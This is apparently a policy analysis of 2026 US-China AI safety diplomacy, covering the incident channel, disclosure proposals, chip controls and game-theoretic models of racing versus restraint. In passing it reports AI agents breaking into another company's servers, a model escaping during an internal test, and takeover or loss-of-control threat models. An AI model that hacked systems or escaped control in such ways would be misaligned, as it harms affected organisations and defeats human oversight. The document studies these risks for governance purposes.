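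The two meanings of "superintelligence" could cause trouble later. In the technical sense, superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so there would be nothing to report through a channel for "SI incidents." In Trump's sense, the term covers all AI, including chatbots and spam filters. The Chinese wording avoids that confusion for now. But if the two governments ever wanted to limit systems far more capable than people, they would need another name for those systems, because Washington already uses "superintelligence" more broadly.

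Both governments also said that their relationship would rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Foreign Minister Wang Yi said fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a paid Chinese supplement in the Los Angeles Times. But as Xi flew home, Trump told reporters that America was leading China "by a lot and we're going to keep it that way", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

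### What would count as an incident?

Some people compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to use it for, or what each side would have to tell the other. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said before the summit that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it.

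Two events from the summer of 2026 show why the definition matters. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and because both companies are American, Washington could have called that a domestic crime, although agents that attack one company's servers could reach Chinese ones next. The Kimi K3 breach in August happened at a British government institute. Beijing might not have known about it before London did, and might have seen no reason to warn Washington about an experiment in Britain. Under the September texts, neither government would have broken a commitment by staying silent about either event.

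A channel also works only if the other side answers. American and Chinese military officials already had phone lines in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The Pentagon then asked for a call between the defence ministers and said that Beijing declined. An AI incident might leave even less time to respond, because software can spread in minutes, and the government whose laboratory caused the problem would have the strongest reasons to delay.

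Bessent described a more ambitious programme in a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". These were his expectations rather than agreed commitments. Sharing testing practices would be useful even without trust, because a laboratory can learn how another tests for deception or hacking ability without seeing the other's model.

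A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

### Liu Chong's plan

Liu Chong has proposed rules that would fill some of these gaps. He works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), the same think tank as Li Yan, so his plan is a sign of what people near the Ministry of State Security might accept, but it does not bind the government.

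He wants the two countries to start by agreeing on terms for AI's risks. That is difficult because the governments can't agree even on a name for the technology, and the Chinese word 安全 covers both a model that escapes human control and one that produces politically embarrassing content. If the agreed definition of "incident" included the second kind, Beijing could ask Washington to act against content that American law protects.

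Liu would then grade responses by how serious the event is. Grading is a sensible answer to the problem Berkowitz raised. Without it, officials must either report everything, which would bury the important warnings, or wait until they are sure that something is a disaster. But the worst incidents may look minor at first. If an agent copies one file to an outside server, that could be a bug or the start of an escape, and the country deciding the grade would be the one that least wants to raise it.

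His plan rules out any exchange of model parameters, which no leading American company would give Beijing. This removes a fear that could keep the talks from starting. The rule protects American companies most, because Chinese developers already publish the parameters of many of their best models. It also limits what either side can check, since experts who can't run a model have to rely on the other country's account of how it behaves.

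The hardest part for Washington to accept is that Liu wants American firms to disclose first. He has some grounds for asking, since the most capable models are American, dangerous behaviour will probably appear in them earlier, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have already published accounts of their own accidents. But a useful disclosure explains what the model could do and how it did it, which may also help a competitor. If Chinese firms disclosed only later, or only when Beijing allowed it, the Americans would have given away information in return for a promise. Asking American firms to go first is also hard to reconcile with the "reciprocity" that both presidents had endorsed. The proposal would be fairer if it required disclosure from any company, in either country, whose model passed an agreed level of capability. American firms would still disclose first for as long as their models were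 ahead.

### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met for the third time that year on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese readout, Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The readout also included a promise of an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

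Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails".

If Bessent is right, the two countries have extended the Lima promise from nuclear weapons to war in general, which would be the largest step so far. But the Chinese version doesn't mention military decisions. "Human control" could include them, or it could just as well mean only that companies should be able to switch off their models. Bessent's wording is also loose. A person who approves a list of targets in the morning is "involved" in a drone swarm's attacks that afternoon, and each army would decide for itself which actions were "major". In any case, an oral agreement reported by one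 side on television is a weak basis for trust.

Trump's phrase is even harder to interpret, because on the same day he told the APEC leaders that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In the speech, quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he called AI "almost completely good" but said some bad elements needed careful management. The two positions are compatible if the guardrails are voluntary and bilateral. They would then be much like his September accord with American technology companies, which has no legal force.

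### China's offer to everyone else

While it negotiates with Washington, Beijing is also making a broader offer that doesn't depend on American consent. Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, a few days after Trump published his plan for American dominance. Li said that controls and monopolies would turn AI into an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies (Cairns, 2025, *China pitches global AI governance group as the US goes it alone*). He called for a governance framework with broad consensus. The plan is a statement of Chinese policy, so it doesn't bind other governments.

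After Trump left the APEC summit in South Korea that autumn, Xi himself promoted a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization that could set rules, increase cooperation and make AI a public good, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai.

The organisation came into being in July 2026, the same month China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at its Shanghai conference. Even if all 28 took full part in the new body, they would make up only about a seventh of the UN's members. The most important absentee is the United States, which rejects regulating AI through international bodies. Without it, the organisation can't set rules for the companies that build the most capable models. The scientist Zeng Yi asked for an international body with the power to act, and the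 one Xi describes falls well short of that. A body that can discuss standards but can't inspect laboratories might spread good practice without being able to stop a dangerous project, Chinese or American.

Beijing's offer to the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa, is more practical. At the group's 2026 summit in New Delhi, Xi proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform. The community would make models easier to find and adapt. The platform could matter more, since it would address the shortage of computing power, which free models do not. But China would have to take that computing power from its own companies or rely on what other members can buy. Users would also depend on whoever ran the cloud, a problem similar to the dependence on a few countries that Li warned against.

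All three proposals fit the story that Chinese leaders tell at home about AI and prosperity. The action plan opposes monopoly, the organisation gives poorer countries a voice, and the BRICS platform would give them tools. In Shanghai, Xi warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", a phrase that invites former colonies to compare American chip controls with their colonial past. This message appeals to governments that fear being left out, but it offers much less to those that fear superintelligence, because wider access to powerful models does not by itself make them controllable.

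Xie Feng thinks openness makes AI safer. In the interview reposted by ChinaTechNews, he pointed out that Hugging Face had used a Chinese open-weight model to help stop OpenAI's agents in July, and said this proved that openness doesn't create insecurity. The incident proves only that an open model can help a defender, since attackers can download the same model.

### Chips and the lead

Beijing sees American chip controls as the main obstacle to cooperation. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. One option was to resume China's ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension of that ban was due to end later that month, according to The Straits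 Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said after the summit that the restrictions on chip sales would stay.

Washington has repeatedly changed its export controls, although American officials call them a matter of national security. In the summer of 2025 it lifted a ban on one of Nvidia's chips for China during trade talks in which Beijing suspended an investigation of the American chemical company DuPont. In December it approved the H200, a decision that Biden's former national security adviser Jake Sullivan called "nuts", as quoted by Brookings. It then tightened the rules in 2026. Chinese negotiators therefore have good reason to think that the controls are negotiable and to keep asking what Washington would accept in return for easing them. The economist Alicia García Herrero says Beijing sees divisions inside the administration behind the latest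 curbs, which gives it a reason to stay close to Trump personally.

For Washington, the obstacle is its lead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", Trump said after the September summit. He put the lead at a year or more, well above most measurements, and mentioned that some people say two. A smaller lead would make his argument more urgent, though, because there would be less to give away. He also said that "they want to stop our progress", so he seems to suspect that calls for restraint are an attempt to catch up, much as *Global Times* suspects that American calls for restraint are an attempt to hold China back.

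These are largely the same dispute, because the chips maintain the American lead. Leaving chips out of the talks avoids the subject Beijing cares about most, but including them would mean asking Washington to trade away its advantage. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, suggested in May that the governments discuss chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere of the AI talks. In November, Xi received Trump warmly three days after the new restrictions and still called for coordination on AI safety. This is only limited evidence that Beijing can keep the subjects apart. Xi had other reasons to be friendly, including a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, and a general call for coordination commits Beijing to much less than opening a Chinese laboratory's records would.

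## Could the two sides' stated interests support restraint on superintelligence?

Coordination on AI safety can range from a hotline between the governments to a ban. Restraint is a demanding form of coordination, in which neither government builds superintelligence, or lets its companies build it, until both are satisfied that people can control it. Each country could still use ordinary AI in its factories and hospitals.

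One argument against restraint, which Thompson often hears, is that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. The claim that China won't slow down is a guess about what Beijing would choose, though people usually treat it as a fact. Beijing's choice depends partly on its own guess about what Washington would do.

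### A worked example

Suppose two countries each decide once whether to restrain or race. The numbers are illustrative, and a higher number means a better outcome for the country making the choice.

| | Other side restrains | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| This side restrains | 3 | 0 − x |
| This side races | 3 + b − x | 1 − x |

The benefit of racing alone, b, is whatever a country gains by reaching superintelligence while its rival holds back, up to a decisive strategic advantage. The expected loss from catastrophe, x, is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the size of the loss. If racing has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 20, x is 0.2, and at 10 percent it is 2. Both sides bear x if either races, because a system that escapes human control would not stay within one country's borders.

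Let q be the probability, in one side's estimation, that the other will restrain. Restraint then gives 3q − (1 − q)x on average, and racing gives q(3 + b − x) + (1 − q)(1 − x). Restraint is at least as good if

q ≥ 1 / (x − b + 1)

Since q can't exceed 1, a country can meet this condition only if x is at least as large as b.

If b = 1 and x = 0, there is a prize and no danger. A side that races gets 4 instead of 3 if the other restrains, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by restraining.

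If the prize stays the same and x rises to 2, racing alone gives only 2, which is worse than the 3 from joint restraint, so the threshold falls to 0.5. A country then restrains itself if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Joint restraint and a joint race are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects the other to do.

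Restraint doesn't require much fear of catastrophe. A country that sees no prize for being first (b = 0) has little reason to race except the worry that its rival will. Even if its fear of catastrophe is low (x = 0.2), it restrains if it is fairly sure its rival will too, with a threshold of about 0.83.

But the two sides may hold different beliefs. If one has b = 1 and x = 0.2, it gets 3.8 by racing alone and 3 by joint restraint, so it races whatever the other does. The other side can predict this. Even if it has no interest in being first, it gets 0.8 by racing too and −0.2 by holding back, so it also races. Inspectors couldn't prevent this, because the first side would race even if it were certain of the other's restraint. Restraint would be possible only if the first side's hopes or fears changed.

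### Where the two narratives fall

The Trump administration's public position is close to b = 1 and x = 0.2. Trump says whoever wins AI wins, and that the technology is almost completely good. Official Chinese texts describe no finish line, which suggests a small b, although Xi has also told the Politburo to win the advantage. If both governments believe what they say, the result is a race, and Beijing would join it even if its calls for human control were sincere.

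Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects large benefits from AI and sees a large risk of catastrophe. Those beliefs could support restraint, but he has so little confidence that Beijing would reciprocate that he wants the biggest possible lead first. Chinese commentators have equally little confidence in American companies, and each side treats the other's distrust as a sign of bad faith.

China's x is the hardest value to estimate. *Qiushi* has printed a warning about human survival, and Thorbecke points out in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that the September safety framework describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and asks whether it could exceed human control. She also cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by Liang Wenfeng, that calls agents' behaviour "untrustworthy". Chen Yixin's silence about extinction and the remark by Huawei's Eric Xu about speeding up to feel the risks suggest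 a lower value. If Xu is right, x will rise as Chinese models improve, but by then the companies will also have more to lose by stopping.

Scott Bessent's claim that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins is about the payoff for coming second, which the example sets at 0. If that payoff is −9 instead, racing against a racing rival gains a country 10 points over restraint, not 1, and with b = 1 and x = 2 the threshold rises from 0.5 to 10/11, or about 0.91. The fear of losing therefore makes a country need much more assurance that its rival will show restraint. But it doesn't turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that is sure of its rival's restraint still does better by restraining itself.

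*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, reaches the same conclusion with a slightly different model. Let W be the value of winning and D the size of the loss in a catastrophe. Racing against a restrained rival stops paying once the probability of catastrophe exceeds

W / (W + D)

If catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, the threshold is a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and the post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given estimates at least that high. The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race.

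One reader of the post objected that a leader's W may differ from the country's. For example, a ruler who expects superintelligence to cure ageing could see it as the difference between dying soon and living for a very long time. The author replied that government decision-makers don't yet think this way, though heads of laboratories might. Both points seem right, and they show that b and x describe the beliefs of a few powerful people, which voters may not share.

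### Can the prize be large and the danger small?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any rival, and argues that building it would then be very dangerous. A system that could overpower a nuclear state would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. It would bring a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when control would be hardest. Rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. The few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government, so an American victory might end American democracy.

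In their illustrative example, a country gets a payoff of 10 if both cooperate, 2 if only it defects, 1 if both defect, and 0 if only it cooperates. It should then cooperate if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that the other will. They conclude that states could manage with verification that is far from perfect.

The argument works well against anyone who expects an overnight victory and gives no thought to control. It is weaker against Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects a fast takeoff but thinks engineers could keep the system under control if America had a comfortable lead. Katzke and Futerman are right that the danger grows with the prize, but its probability is a separate question, and x depends on both the size of the danger and its probability. They also acknowledge that a rational state may race despite knowing the risks. If Washington sees a 10 percent chance of disaster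 from its own project and a 20 percent chance that China will otherwise build superintelligence first, and considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence.

Talk of a race can change b and q. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and advise Washington to avoid provoking it. Americans who describe superintelligence as a route to global dominance are telling Beijing that b is large and that they intend to get it. Rendall and colleagues also want the United States to improve safety on its own, which needs no agreement with China.

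### What two countries and one choice leave out

The simplest published models share the example's main weakness of assuming that both sides see the world alike. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that choose between a normal and an accelerated programme, with exactly one of them developing AGI. Cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived risks of acceleration exceed the benefit of being first, which is much the same comparison as x against b. But the model gives both countries the same information and perceptions. Abraham and colleagues recommend building agreements on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows the danger, knows that the other knows it, and so on. The two governments are some way from that, since they can't agree on what to call AI.

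Many firms are racing, too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams to build the first AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds another team's win, from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

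In this model, if enmity is 1, differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as abandoning all safety, and nobody knows how capable any team is, then two teams take no risks. With five teams, the probability of disaster is 60 percent, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by being careless. Halving enmity among the five cuts that probability to 20 percent. A deal between Washington and Beijing would therefore achieve little if each government let its own companies compete as before, although a government that controlled its companies could make them act as one team.

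Information can also make disaster more likely. With the same two teams, the probability rises from zero to 33 percent if each knows its own capability, and to about 42 percent if each also knows the other's. The leader then sees exactly how close its rival is and gives up just enough safety to stay ahead. Published rankings of American and Chinese models already supply some of this knowledge. Inspectors would do better to report whether a laboratory is following the rules than how good its models are. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of trust, so governments can't simply hide everything.

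The two countries are also in unequal positions, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, takes into account. In its model, a country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses to work on safety and still wins has none. Because a country's own pause reduces the danger, pausing can make sense even while the rival races, which is never true in the simple example above.

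Measure the cost of catastrophe against the benefit of a safe victory, and let the winner take everything. If the countries are level and fairly certain what it takes to build superintelligence, the formulas give these results:

- Each country pauses if the other does, once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good.
- Each pauses even if the other races, once it is about 8.9 times as bad.

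If one country has a lead that gives it an 88 percent chance of winning, it will pause against a racing rival once catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as victory is good, since it will probably win anyway. The other country will keep racing until that ratio reaches about 3.6, even if the leader has paused. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

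This expresses the American fear of China mathematically. The fear is partly reasonable, because a country that expects to lose everything has little reason to be careful. But the follower's incentive depends on how much the winner gains. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the follower stops at about 2.2. The follower's speed in the model also doesn't depend on the leader's, whereas Chinese laboratories learn so much from American ones that an American pause would slow them down too.

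Roussel and colleagues think restraint is becoming more likely because more people believe that losing control of AI would be harmful. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and new government AI safety institutes. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Most of their political evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, when Biden was president. Polls may matter more for the next American president than for the current one. In a February 2026 Pew survey cited in the forum post, 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too fast and 2 percent said too slowly.

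Progress is gradual, so governments choose repeatedly. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, finds that this repetition makes competition between the United States and China worse. In his single-round version, cooperation would bring the most growth, but both countries sabotage each other. "Wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike add to the instability. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. Game theorists often expect repetition to help because a player who cheats can be punished in a later round. It probably fails to help here because a breakthrough could end the game before that happens.

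A pause may also become harder to sustain over time. Roussel and colleagues point out that the first months of safety work might be very valuable and later months less so, while the temptation to be first remains. An agreement would need a rule for how it ends, or each side will start to prepare for the other's exit.

### Could each side check?

Verification works by raising q, a country's confidence that its rival will show restraint, so how good it has to be depends on the country's other beliefs. In the illustrative cases, a country needs to be 50 percent sure of its rival's restraint if it greatly fears catastrophe, about 83 percent sure if it has little fear of catastrophe and sees no prize, and 91 percent sure if it believes coming second would be ruinous.

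Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because superintelligence would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could detect some of what satellites miss. They draw on research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating can also reveal so much about a country's defences that it leaves the country less safe than an arms race would. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training clusters apart from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors can visit one without seeing the other.

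Their case depends on being able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI, which has become harder since 2024. Zhipu and DeepSeek in China, like OpenAI and Anthropic in America, pursue AGI or self-improving systems inside the same companies that sell chatbots and programming tools. An inspector who found a large cluster would still have to find out what it was being used to train. Katzke and Futerman accept that training spread over many sites, or methods that need fewer chips, would make the distinction even harder to draw. Rendall and colleagues add that AI can't be counted like aircraft or missiles and that existing tests measure it badly, though they also think advanced AI might one day help monitor agreements.

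Inspectors could more easily verify a limit on the size of training runs than a ban on superintelligence. A limit would restrict projects that rely on scale, which are mostly American, and might miss a more efficient Chinese one, so Washington would probably object.

### Would Beijing restrain its own laboratories?

Beijing might restrain its companies without any agreement. According to Global Times's summary, the November 2026 *New York Times* opinion article argued that China will also panic about AI and clamp down on its companies. On this account, Americans who hesitate to slow AI down because they fear losing the lead to China should be patient.

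In the illustrative game, no country restrains itself while its rival races, however much it fears catastrophe, because it suffers the loss x either way. That changes if racing also causes a harm, y, that falls only on the country doing it. If y is greater than 1, a country does better to restrain itself even when its rival races. For the Party, y could be the political damage from a Chinese model that knocks out a power grid or helps people to organise against the government. That damage would be no smaller if an American laboratory continued to race. Beijing's preoccupation with political security is therefore a decent reason to expect it to act against its own companies, even though it is a poor guide to whether Beijing fears extinction.

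The Chinese government has restrained its technology companies before. Regulators delayed Baidu's chatbot for months, and years of unpredictable rules scared investors away from Chinese technology. More recently, Hsu writes in *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic* that the authorities have reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to some Chinese AI.

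Global Times answers that there is no panic in China "now or on the horizon", because that is not how the country's governance works. It credits policy guidance for China's progress and says AI safety measures are already in place. It does see a danger that American hawks will use the controversy to restrict chips further. It concludes that China will press ahead with its own technology more firmly as the American debate becomes more unsettled.

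A nationalist tabloid is a weak source on what the leadership would do in an emergency, and officials rarely say in advance that they would panic. But the reply exposes a gap in the original argument, because alarm in Beijing could tighten control without slowing development. Officials might respond to a frightening model by supervising its developer closely and giving that developer more money.

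ChinaTalk explored this in July 2026 with three fictional scenarios. Tang Jie of Zhipu had told Elon Musk that before the end of the year China would match Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at hacking. ChinaTalk imagines that Zhipu succeeds with a model called GLM 6.

In one scenario, Zhipu publishes the weights. Security researchers soon find that the model can discover unknown flaws, while companies around the world rush to use it because it is cheap. Beijing weighs the risk of cyberattacks on Chinese firms against the chance to take the global market, and lets the release stand. Washington urges American laboratories to publish something comparable. China introduces a stricter licence only for later models, which it tests for hacking ability as well as political content.

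In another scenario, Zhipu warns the internet regulator and offers the model to ministries and large state companies first. They use it to repair their own systems, while the Ministry of State Security uses it to look for flaws to exploit abroad. Officials then keep evaluating the model because none of them wants to be blamed for releasing it. They allow a heavily restricted public version only when American models pull further ahead.

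In the last, the state and the laboratory keep the model to themselves, and outsiders hear only rumours.

ChinaTalk offers these stories as ways to prepare for different outcomes, not as forecasts. Even so, nobody in them stops training more powerful models. Limits on release protect against criminals who would download a model, but do little about a model that escapes during an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July. The secret model would be the worst case for an agreement because a foreign government couldn't tell whether a laboratory was holding back or racing covertly. In the second scenario, American progress ends the caution, so even alarmed officials may not stay cautious while their rival races.

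Washington has behaved similarly. ChinaTalk quotes a description of the White House's response to Mythos as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" for the most advanced models. An administration that opposes regulation restricted access when a specific danger frightened it. Both governments seem more willing to control who uses a powerful model than to stop companies from building the next one.

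### How feasible do specialists think a deal is?

Chang Jun Yan, who teaches military studies at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thinks a US-China agreement to regulate AI development is practically impossible. In a BBC article that Prensa Libre published in Spanish before the September summit, he argues that AI is a core national security interest for both countries, so they are very unlikely to cooperate on slower and safer development. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, is more hopeful in the same article. She sees clear signs that both governments understand the risks the same way, and she thinks China has technical reasons to cooperate, because its developers could learn how their models behave abroad and find weaknesses in them.

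Chang's reason is weaker than he suggests, because Washington and Moscow limited nuclear weapons even though those weapons were central to their security. Thibaut's evidence supports cooperation on safety better than it supports restraint, because two governments can agree about the danger and each still prefer to be the one that takes the risk.

Matt Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries "is real", even though he doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage. These views are compatible because an ordinary commercial or military edge is enough to create a prisoner's dilemma if leaders think the danger is smaller than that edge. His doubts also suggest a way out, since persuading leaders that the advantage is modest would lower b without anyone having to frighten them.

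The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, said in an editorial that a binding accord was achievable at the September summit. It proposed rules to contain AI that improves itself, joint early warning of AI-driven cyber and biological threats, and compulsory outside audits before release. The presidents agreed on a dialogue and a channel for incidents. These cover part of the early-warning proposal and neither of the other two.

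That result fits the example quite well, because early warning requires little sacrifice and gives up none of the prize. The same is true of the 2024 promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, where b was close to zero and x was enormous, so each side could keep its word without trusting the other much. Limits on self-improving AI are different because companies in both countries believe the prize lies in building it. The two governments could probably agree sooner on rules for particular uses that neither wants, such as AI that attacks power grids without a human order.
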